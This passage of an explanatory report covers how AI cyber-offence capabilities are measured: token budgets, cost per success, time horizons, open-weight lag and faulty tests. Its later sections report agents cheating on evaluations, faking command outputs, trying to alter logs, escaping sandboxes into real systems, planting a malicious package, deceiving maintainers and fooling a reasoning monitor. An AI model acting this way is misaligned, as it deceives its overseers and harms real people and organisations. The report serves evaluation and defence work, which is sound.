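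The researchers used the same runs to measure success at every budget. For each run, they recorded the number of tokens, κ, used by the time it first succeeded. The run counts as a failure at budgets below κ and as a success at κ or above. For example, a run that found the flag after 12 million tokens scores 0 at 10 million and 1 at 20 million. Averaging these scores over all the runs gives a curve of success rate against budget. The method assumes that an agent would have behaved the same way under a smaller budget, which is less safe if the agent is given its budget and plans around it.

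Such a curve has to flatten somewhere, and the team checked whether it had done so by the end of the test. They divided the points gained over the last doubling of the budget by log₁₀ 2, which converts the gain into points per tenfold increase in tokens. They treated a converted gain under one point as a plateau.

On the contest tasks, none of the ten models had reached a plateau at 50 million tokens. But by the definition used, a model counts as still improving if as few as two of its 355 runs first succeed in the second half of the budget. AISI's agents solved about 8% of the contest tasks only after 10 million tokens, which is stronger evidence that large budgets matter.

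On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview had levelled off, probably because Sonnet 4.5 had got stuck early in the attack and Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps. AISI's earlier paper on the ranges, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, reported no plateau, but it covered models only up to February 2026.

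The study also compared older and newer models on the contest tasks. It counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two of the five runs solved it, to exclude lucky successes. From the oldest model to the newest, the chance that a task of average difficulty was within reach rose by an estimated 49 percentage points. On tasks within reach, the share of successful runs rose by 22 percentage points, and the newest model needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest. That token comparison covers different tasks for different models, but on the 27 tasks that every model could solve, the newest still needed only about 40% as many.

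More tokens help less in some other fields. Nearly doubling the usual budget on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, added 0.3 points. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. AISI suspects extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running an exploit.

A tester with a fixed number of tokens can also choose between one long run and several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two on their non-security benchmarks, of which TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, is probably the closest to security work. With 10 million tokens, a single run solved 65.7% of its tasks, while ten runs of 1 million each solved 72.0%, counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. With less than 5 million in total, the single run did better, because the short runs ended before they made much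 progress. Splitting the budget helped newer models less, and for Claude Opus 4.6 one long run was better even at 10 million.

### Turns, tokens, time or money?

Each way of limiting a run favours some models over others.

| Cap on | Example | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 300 per run in ExploitBench | Ignores prices and connection speed | A turn can contain one short command or pages of reasoning |
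| Tokens | 2.5 or 50 million per run in AISI's contest tasks | Follows the amount of text the model processes | Depends on how much old text the scaffold makes the model reread |
| Time | Two hours per run in ExploitGym | Resembles a real deadline | Penalises a model whose servers are slow or busy |
| Money | $2.10 per run in Kassianik and colleagues' tests | Puts cheap and expensive models on equal terms | Gives a different result whenever prices change |

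Capping spending instead of tokens can greatly change how many tokens each model gets. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a run of 100 million tokens on one of AISI's ranges cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model. Under the same spending cap, DeepSeek would therefore get about 70 times as many tokens as Claude.

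Many scores are published without the resource limits or number of runs used. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources, such as developers' announcements and public rankings, mostly for benchmarks outside security. A token limit was missing from 69% of them, a time limit from 77%, and a cost limit from 93%. More than half didn't state the number of runs per task.

Irregular has proposed a measure called cost per success, the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeed. It can help testers choose a spending cap for each run. Suppose ten runs capped at $1 cost $10 and produce one success, so a success costs $10. With a cap of $5, the ten runs cost $30 and six succeed, so a success costs $5. If the testers raise the cap to $50, one more run succeeds, but the other three fail after spending the full $50 each. The total is now $175 for seven successes, or $25 each. AISI and Irregular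 found the same fall and rise on their own difficult tasks. Testers who want value for money can use the cap with the lowest cost per success, but estimating the most a model can do requires a higher one.

At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average contest run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. The cost of a full evaluation depends mainly on the number of tasks and repeats.

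Kassianik and colleagues compared attack and defence mainly by limiting how much money each agent could spend, and didn't tell the agents about the limit. The table gives the cost per success for five models, calculated from their totals for 117 runs. The paper's own "cost per solve" is three times as high because it divides the cost of all three runs per task by the average number of tasks solved per run.

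| Model | Cap | Successful runs | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $2.10 | 110 | $42.47 | $0.39 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $2.10 | 101 | $48.88 | $0.48 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $0.80 | 89 | $30.43 | $0.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $2.10 | 93 | $40.66 | $0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.10 | 89 | $94.58 | $1.06 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $2.10 | 11 | $1.55 | $0.14 |

DeepSeek v4 Flash costs far less per token than GPT-5.5 but no less per success at the same spending cap, partly because it made about seven times as many tool calls. Raising its cap from $0.80 to $2.10 produced 12 more successes for an extra $18.45, or about $1.54 each. That is more than four times the average cost per success under the lower cap.

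GPT-5.6 Sol appears cheapest only because it refused 106 of the 117 runs, and a refusal costs almost nothing. Cost per success should therefore appear next to the success rate and the number of refusals. The totals also leave out the cost of running the computers and of people's time, which may exceed the cost of the model for a real security team.

### What is a time horizon?

Scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare, and any one benchmark eventually saturates. In 2025 METR, a research non-profit, proposed measuring models by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length is the time a task takes people. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success.

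*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) summarises the calculation. Testers plot success against the base-2 logarithm of the human time for each task, so that each doubling of task length takes up equal space. They then fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100% on short tasks to nearly zero on long ones. It can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon and s sets how steeply the curve falls. If h is 60 minutes and s is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a 15-minute task, 50% on a one-hour task and 20% on a four-hour task. Its 80% horizon is then 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. With a steeper curve, the two horizons are closer together.

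A one-hour horizon refers to the time a human needs for the task, and the agent may finish in minutes. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) warns against reading the horizon as how long an agent works or can be left alone.

The curve can also be read as a rate of failure. If an agent were equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, its success rate would have a half-life, and a model with a one-hour horizon would succeed on 25% of two-hour tasks. Toby Ord found in 2025 that this pattern fitted METR's data well, but in 2026 he concluded that the failure rate seems to fall as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards* argues that comparing different tasks can't establish this. Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate on every task, but the rate is higher for some kinds of task than others. The runs that get far will mostly be on the easier kinds, so the overall failure rate will fall even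 though the rate within each run stays constant.

The difference matters when someone extends a curve to tasks longer than any in the test. For a model with a one-hour horizon, the half-life rule predicts 0.4% success on eight-hour tasks, while the logistic curve with s = 1 predicts 11%.

### AISI's estimates for security tasks

AISI calculates time horizons from its private contest tasks, using the stricter 80% threshold and a cap of 2.5 million tokens. It put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 16 minutes, an estimate that applies only to tasks similar to those in the suite.

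AISI then fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models over time. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months, or grew 2.8 times a year. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, or 5.9 times a year, using the trend since late 2024. Leaving out any one model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculated a similar doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks.

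Outside estimates of the pace for security work are broadly similar. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied METR's method to five benchmarks and found a doubling time of about 5 months. A Lyptus Research study with ten security professionals found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 and 9.8 months since 2019, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

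The horizon estimates themselves differ much more. Peters estimated that the best models of July 2025 had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes. AISI's estimate for Sonnet 4.5, which came out two months later, is 16 minutes at the harder 80% threshold. Two months of progress can't explain a gap that large. The human solve times probably explain much of it. Peters relied heavily on first solve times from Cybench, which record how long the fastest team in a contest took to solve a task. A task that takes a typical expert an hour may have a first solve time of 15 minutes, and a model that solves it is credited with only 15 minutes. Peters acknowledged that this could have made the estimates too low.

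According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 452*, the Lyptus study found that the best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, had a 50% horizon of 3.2 hours with 2 million tokens per task.

AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and used experts' guesses for the rest. If the guesses are all too high by the same factor, every horizon is too long but the doubling time stays the same. If experts overestimate long tasks more than short ones, the doubling time is also too short.

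### Why the method broke down

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were far above AISI's trend in spring 2026, but AISI couldn't measure how far. Estimating an 80% horizon requires tasks that the model sometimes fails. AISI's suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six in every run. GPT-5.5 solved five of them in every run, and the sixth as well after AISI removed the token cap. These results suggest that success rates drop somewhere beyond the longest tasks, but there were too few failures to estimate where.

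The human times are also least reliable for these tasks, because AISI had few timings for them. AISI couldn't tell whether the two models' results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

AISI says that without the cap of 2.5 million tokens, models succeed too often for a horizon to be calculated. But a capped horizon partly measures how efficiently a model uses tokens. One recent model's 80% horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when the budget went from 2.5 to 50 million tokens. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, which would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9. The 14-hour horizon at 50 million tokens is longer than the 12-hour task that AISI had described as its longest, so it depends on the shape of the fitted curve as well as on results.

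METR had the same trouble with software tasks, although its suite was larger. In January, it had expanded the suite to 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Two months later, it tested an early version of Mythos Preview and estimated a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, as The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports. *The Customer Is the Builder* follows METR's rule and excludes models with horizons above 16 hours from its trend lines.

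Adding long tasks would help, but calibrating each one takes days of an expert's time. Stricter thresholds need even more tasks. METR (2026) estimates that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or unfair. If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

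AISI also uses time to compare open-weight models with closed ones. For each open-weight model, it looks for the leading closed model with a similar score and counts the months between their release dates. Defenders can use this lag to estimate how long they have before anyone can download a model as capable as today's best closed models.

In July 2026, AISI tested two open-weight models on its cyber ranges and on 70 contest tasks. The contest tests used five runs of up to 2.5 million tokens each.

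| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Contest tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Contest tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | None, but it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

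AISI's overall figure of 4 to 7 months describes the best open-weight model on each kind of test, so DeepSeek V4-Pro's result on The Last Ones falls outside it. AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the gap for AI in general at 4 to 8 months, based on outside data.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, too late for that comparison. The British institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested it together, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rates it "significantly below" the leading models. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The top US models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). Kimi K3 did not run its own code using any of the 41 flaws, while the leading models did so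 with 20 on average.

On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps with up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps and the leading US models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in 1 of 10 runs, so the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from under 1% to about 45%. The US models ran without their safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards were on, but they didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

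The assessment also rates models on a combined ability scale, where a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. A model with an even chance of solving a task would have a 91% chance if its rating were 400 points higher. Kimi K3's rating is especially uncertain because it is based on ExploitBench alone, while the other models' ratings are based on several tests.

The joint assessment doesn't give a lag in months, but AISI's earlier results suggest that Kimi K3 was roughly five months behind on The Last Ones. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, averaged 16 steps on that range with the same token limit. A model can score far below the leaders but be only a few months behind if the leaders have improved quickly, as they did in April. When the closed models make little progress, a small difference in score can correspond to a long lag.

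AISI's December comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5 puts the lag at five months, measured to the publication of Kimi's weights, but it is about four months if measured to Kimi's release. The match between the two models is also uncertain. AIAIAI.FYI reports 3 and 2 finishes in ten runs. The 95% intervals for those rates are 7% to 65% and 3% to 56%, so the closed model that Kimi matches could be somewhat older or newer than Mythos 5.

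A lag measured at equal token budgets also leaves out price. On contest tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, so one Opus attempt cost as much as about 45 DeepSeek attempts. If DeepSeek had only a one-in-twenty chance of solving a harder task, 45 independent attempts would give it a 90% chance of at least one success. Failed runs usually cost more than successful ones, so the same money would buy fewer than 45 attempts at the harder task. Even so, an attacker who can afford many attempts may be less far behind than the lag in months suggests.

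## How can a test go wrong?

Extra runs reduce the effect of luck on a score, but they can't correct a faulty test. An agent that remembers the answer to a puzzle will succeed in every run, and an agent whose target is missing a file will fail in every run. Both results look precise but are wrong. Scores are too high when agents remember answers, find them online or cheat, and too low when tasks are broken, limits are too tight or servers fail.

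### Remembered answers

Contamination is hard to rule out because developers rarely publish their training data. The most striking sign of it in security testing is still a Claude 3 model's record on New York University's contest. The model beat the median human team on the 2022 final but scored zero in both rounds of 2023, which took place after its training data ended. Memorised solutions are the most likely explanation, though the 2023 puzzles may also have suited the model less well.

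Comparing scores on old and new tasks, or on public and private ones, can reveal whether a model has memorised particular answers. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler problem, "bench-maxxing", in which developers train a model on a benchmark's format and kind of environment. The paper's hypothesis is that a model that knows how contest puzzles usually work will score higher even on puzzles it has never seen. If this is right, comparing public and private tasks in the same format would miss the effect, because both scores would rise.

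### Answers found during a run

An agent can also find the answer during the test. Known flaws in real software have database entries, patches and write-ups, and old contest puzzles have published solutions. Long runs give an agent more time to search for them. Abdelnabi and colleagues cite a case from BrowseComp, a benchmark that asks agents to find obscure information on the web. After processing roughly 30 million tokens, agents began to recognise that they were taking a test and searched for the benchmark's specification. AISI allows more than three times as many tokens for a run on The Last Ones.

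Some agents cheat on security tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examines how often this happens. AISI counts an action as cheating if it breaks the rules or goes outside the task's scope to reach the goal by a shortcut. Common examples were searching the internet for solutions, attacking a machine other than the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. Nobody had prompted the agents to cheat. A language model read the records of the runs and flagged the attempts.

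Every model that AISI tested sometimes tried to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates over 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. Each rate has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the order of the three OpenAI models could be due to chance.

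The rates count attempts to cheat, though the article's title doesn't make this clear. The automatic monitor can miss attempts, so the true rates may be higher. AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability score, and says that to the best of its knowledge its results include no successful cheating.

Asking the model afterwards isn't a reliable way to detect cheating. The models described their attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

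Cheating can make a score almost meaningless. When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same kind of agent. The estimate depended mostly on how METR treated the runs where it detected cheating.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
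| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The first rule underestimates the model if it could have solved some of those tasks without cheating, while the last credits it with work it didn't do. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It also thinks the prompt and the wording of the tasks influence how much a model cheats, so another tester might have found a different rate of cheating.

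### Tasks that nobody can solve

Faulty tasks usually lower scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that for 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer before July 2026. Some of these tasks may be impossible and others just very hard. If all 198 were impossible, even a perfect agent could score only 78% on the original set.

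Published fault rates are rare, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives one for the environments in which the company trains its models. Like agentic benchmarks, these environments combine tasks with automatic scoring. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped changing them for about a month while it checked them, and it flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems ranging from broken tasks to scoring that a model could exploit. In some cases, human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. A small public benchmark may have fewer faults because outsiders also examine it, but its builders can make the same mistakes.

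Testers also have to decide how to treat a task they couldn't run properly. Anthropic couldn't run five of the Cybench puzzles and left them out of Claude Mythos Preview's score, which was 100%. Counting them as failures would have lowered it to 87.5%. Leaving them out was reasonable, because the model never had a fair attempt at them, but readers need to know about it. The same goes for GPT-6 Astra's run on Zero Energy, which a computing fault cut short. Tight limits are harder to spot but can matter just as much. Loosening them doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on OpenAI's newer V8 flaws.

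A broken task can even raise a score, because an agent that can't solve it honestly may try to cheat. AISI gave a model a security task that a set-up mistake had made impossible. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it attempted to reach AISI's evaluation systems from outside and set off a security alert. OpenAI saw the same pattern on a larger scale. When agents began to exchange unauthorised messages about ExploitGym, 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved.

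### BrokenBench

In May 2026, Abdelnabi and colleagues argued that security tests are especially exposed to cheating. They illustrated this with an invented benchmark called BrokenBench. Each task puts an agent in a container with a program that has one known flaw. The agent has to identify the type of flaw, find the function that contains it and write a proof of concept. The correct answers are stored outside the container, on the machine that runs it.

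In one scenario, the agent finds a weakness in the container, escapes, reads the answers and submits a perfect solution to every task without ever studying the program. A grader that compares submissions with the answer key would give it 100%.

In most fields, cheating on a test takes a different skill from the one the test measures. Getting better at answering medical questions, for example, doesn't make an agent better at breaking into the computer that stores the answers. But a security benchmark measures the ability to find and use weaknesses in computer systems, and the benchmark is itself a computer system. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore call cheating and competence expressions of the same capability, and conclude that the test environment has to be more secure than the target. If the target is a thoroughly examined encryption library and the test runs on an average Linux system,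 escaping the container may be easier than breaking the library.

The BrokenBench agent's score is misleading because exploiting one weakness in the container gets it credit for every flaw it was supposed to find, whether or not it could have found any of them. Escaping from a container is still a real skill, and it may be harder than some of the tasks.

AISI's results support part of this argument. More capable models didn't attempt to cheat more often, and AISI thinks a model's training largely determines how often it tries. But the argument is about the ability to cheat, and a stronger model that tries equally often may succeed more often. The argument applies best to attacks on the test environment, because looking up a published solution takes hardly any security skill and weak agents can do it too.

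Abdelnabi and colleagues also claim that current benchmarks depend almost entirely on "inner protections" (the agent's training to behave) and hardly at all on "outer protections" (the barriers around the agent). This is too sweeping, since ExploitBench grades each submission on untouched copies of V8 with unpredictable challenges. ExploitGym fits the claim better. Its designers intended that an agent could get the flag only by running unauthorised code, but Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that agents in OpenAI's tests took less than four hours to find a general way of producing correct flags without solving the tasks. OpenAI's version of the benchmark also lacked the second check, on whether a run used the right flaw, so a flag obtained by cheating could have counted as a success.

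### Do the remedies work?

One remedy that Abdelnabi and colleagues propose is the canary, a hidden random string that an honest agent has no reason to see. Test builders already put canaries in benchmark files. If a model can later recite the string, its training data included those files. The researchers want testers to place canaries in the running environment too, because an agent that repeats one has accessed something it shouldn't have. Irregular's FrontierCyber uses the same technique to confirm success, giving an agent credit for getting past a phone's protections if it mentions the oddly named app on the phone.

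A canary is easy to add to an answer file, but it only catches an agent that repeats it. An agent that reads the file and copies out only the answer will go undetected. Finding the canary in an agent's output is therefore strong evidence of cheating, but its absence is only weak evidence that the agent didn't cheat.

Keeping answers out of the agent's reach is a stronger protection, but the fictional agent reached BrokenBench's answers even though they were outside the container. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend isolation enforced by hardware, with separate access permissions for the agent and the answers. The grader can also avoid storing an answer, as ExploitBench's does by generating a new random challenge each time. ExploitGym also creates new flags for each run, but agents still found a way to produce them, so new answers must also be impossible to predict.

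Testers can look for such weaknesses in advance by telling an agent to cheat. Abdelnabi and colleagues cite an audit in which agents cheated on programming and command-line tests, including SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, with success rates of up to 100%. They suggest spending a fixed amount, such as $10,000, on agents that try to break the benchmark. If the agents fail, and solving the tasks honestly costs less than that, high scores probably come from honest work.

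A rehearsal works less well if the real test is much larger. Over roughly a week, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents shared what they learned about cheating on ExploitGym, according to Greenblatt. A rehearsal with a few separate agents might not have revealed what that many could do together. A stronger model also needs a new rehearsal.

Reading transcripts catches many kinds of error, but there are far too many transcripts for people to read. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 evaluation runs for signs of unintended internet access. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained another incident. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a simpler scan had flagged.

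A transcript can also mislead its readers. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examined about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI's tests and found that over 7% contained command outputs that agents had deliberately faked while working out how to hide their cheating. The faked outputs that the investigators saw were simple trials and easy to notice. The agents also tried to alter the logs that the transcripts came from, but the investigators saw no sign that they succeeded.

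Automatic monitors can be misled too. Anthropic took a monitor that reads models' reasoning and ran it on the company's own serious incidents. The monitor missed the worst one because, based on the model's reasoning, it judged the environment to be simulated. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend that monitoring run outside the agent's environment and record the code the agent writes, the tools it uses and the files it opens. An auditor can then check what the agent did without relying on the agent's account.

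Such audits would also catch unintentional errors. In another BrokenBench scenario, the agent writes a program to test the target, and the program crashes because of its own flaw. The agent attributes the crash to the target, and a grader that checks only for a crash counts this as a success. CyberGym avoids this problem by running the agent's input on the benchmark's own copies of the software.

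### How long does a test last?

Security tests go out of date faster than most because researchers keep finding and patching flaws. Abdelnabi and colleagues compare today's benchmarks with early datasets for testing intrusion detectors, which researchers used for over a decade though they were obsolete within two years. They expect CyberGym's 1,507 flaws and Cybench's 40 puzzles to age similarly as the answers enter training data. New kinds of flaws that the old sets don't cover will also appear.

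Many tests saturate before they go out of date. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, quoted by Axios, warned that tests meant to be hard for years now saturate within months. ExploitBench, whose first results date from May 2026, was saturated by September.

At least one public security benchmark was still unsaturated in May 2026, when no public model ran its own code on any ExploitBench flaw in the main test. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, therefore went too far when he told Axios that his company had concluded by the end of 2025 that such benchmarks were "totally saturated" and "useless". Armadin's agents also combined extra training with human expertise, and the company sells AI security testing. It is harder to dismiss Slater's larger complaint that the tests measure only the basics and reveal little about how much effort or money a long attack in a realistic network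 would take.

Replacing a test takes a lot of work. The Zero Energy range took five months to build, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it every time in the first results AISI published. The range can still separate weaker models from stronger ones, but it can't measure further progress among the strongest models.

Abdelnabi and colleagues would prefer a benchmark that works like a consumer price index, with tasks that change as the software in use changes. New tasks could come from recent entries in vulnerability databases, from regular contests, or from agents that plant flaws in real programs. But an agent that writes tasks may have the same blind spots as the agent being tested, and the benchmark could drift towards the few kinds of flaw that both handle well.

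Changing the set of tasks also makes scores from different years hard to compare. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest keeping a stable set of tasks alongside the new ones. Testers could also run a few models on both the old and new sets before retiring the old one. GPT-6 Astra scored far lower on OpenAI's newer V8 flaws than on ExploitBench, which shows how much scores can change between sets, although the two tests also had different rules.

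Keeping test tasks private slows contamination, but it stops outsiders from finding faults or repeating the results. Some tests are becoming even less open. Axios reported in July that US federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for benchmarking the strongest models. Private tasks can also leak. During OpenAI's July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset.

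### Tests that reached real systems

That incident was one of several in 2026 in which models under test got into real computer systems outside the test. Where the developers have published details, the models were running with some safeguards off so that the testers could measure their full ability. Only some of the tests were meant to give the agents internet access.

In July, during runs of ExploitGym, OpenAI's agents got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. An internal research model drove most of the activity and GPT-5.6 Sol roughly 5%, according to Greenblatt. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. In their written reasoning, they most often said they were trying to learn how ExploitGym's scorer worked so that they could trick it. They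 had read about the second check in the ExploitGym paper and thought it might reject their flags. OpenAI's version didn't include that check, so the break-in didn't help them.

The disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes contest tasks supplied by Irregular. The prompts told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Including one found in August, there were four incidents across seven runs. In the incident that concerns Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package into a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target.

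OpenAI (2026) disclosed a similar case in Irregular's tests of its own models. An agent that was supposed to be offline exploited a real website whose address matched a fictional company's name. Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company during security testing. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes this to a configuration error. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full account after its investigation. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies during tests.

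AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models on two cyber ranges in late July. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and deceived people to win approval for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

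Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These aren't reliable rates for the two models, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and later agents found and reused what an earlier one had left behind.

### Were the models or the tests at fault?

In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures, because the models had been told in their prompts that there was no internet access and appeared to believe it. In September it withdrew that judgement, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

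Anthropic reran the models from points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking when the signs that the system was real became clearer, and stopped only when they were unmistakable. Other copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the history, were much more likely to recognise that the outputs came from a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had been reckless about possible harm.

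Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This suggests the prompts were part of the problem, because none of them specified which systems were in scope.

In a simulated contest task that could be solved only by going out of scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did in about 30%. The newer models took such actions only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true here, so the 30% figure may not apply to real systems.

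OpenAI blamed its models' tendency to cheat, persist at seemingly impossible tasks, communicate without authorisation and adopt goals from other agents. It also blamed its own monitoring, because it hadn't applied its monitors of models' reasoning to these evaluations. It estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. One internal team had seen early signs in May. In a later test on ExploitGym, agents were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the scaffold and system prompt of the public ChatGPT. Agents may therefore behave this way more often in the bare scaffolds that testers use to measure ability than in the products that customers use.

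AISI listed several causes. Errors in some prompts led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. Nobody had told the agents how they could use the internet, and AISI had no system designed to monitor the tests as they ran. But these faults don't explain everything, because in some runs the agent had all the instructions it needed and still went outside the range.

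### New rules for testers

Anthropic now asks everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced security safeguards to follow a set of practices, which it applies to its own tests as well:

- Run the test in a hardened environment with no internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Have the model look for ways out first, under close supervision, and tell it to stop and report if it finds one.
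- Confirm that the task has a solution.
- State which targets and actions are in scope, and phrase limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" stays valid if someone leaves a connection open, while "You do not have internet access" becomes false.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and end the run if it goes out of scope.

OpenAI has strengthened the isolation of its test machines. It also now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in every evaluation that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The company is also training models to report a broken task or stop safely instead of looking for a way around it.

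AISI is adding detailed network controls, live monitoring and checks that the intended route works. It will also require a reason for opening a range's internet connection, which used to be open by default. Besides improving safety, closing the connection stops an agent from finding the answer online, but the test may then understate the agent's ability, because a real attacker could look up documentation or download a tool. Testers should therefore report whether the agent had internet access, along with the model, the scaffold and the token budget.

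## What do the results say about attacks on real organisations?

A well-run test can show that an agent took over a practice network in 3 of 10 runs. A hospital judging its own risk also needs to know how its network differs from the practice network and whether an attacker could get the same help from the model.

### What the tests leave out

Most tests have no defenders who respond to alarms, so a clumsy attack scores as well as a quiet one.

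Most ranges also have no users. Attackers often get into a company by deceiving an employee, and *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) lists phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving access) among the main ways in. A range that starts the agent inside the network skips this step, so it can't show whether the model would have fooled anyone or whether an employee would have reported the message.

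A modest score can be more worrying than it looks, because an attacker can choose among thousands of targets instead of the single one in a test. With a foothold in 100 networks like The Last Ones, an attacker whose agent succeeds 3 times in 10 would take over about 30 of them. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a US congressional subcommittee that poorly defended targets, such as small operators in water, energy, health care and local government, may not have been worth a skilled attacker's effort in the past. He said automation will probably change this.

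Tight token budgets, simple scaffolds and the usual rule that the agent must work alone all make benchmark results understate a model's ability.

### Skilled partners and novices

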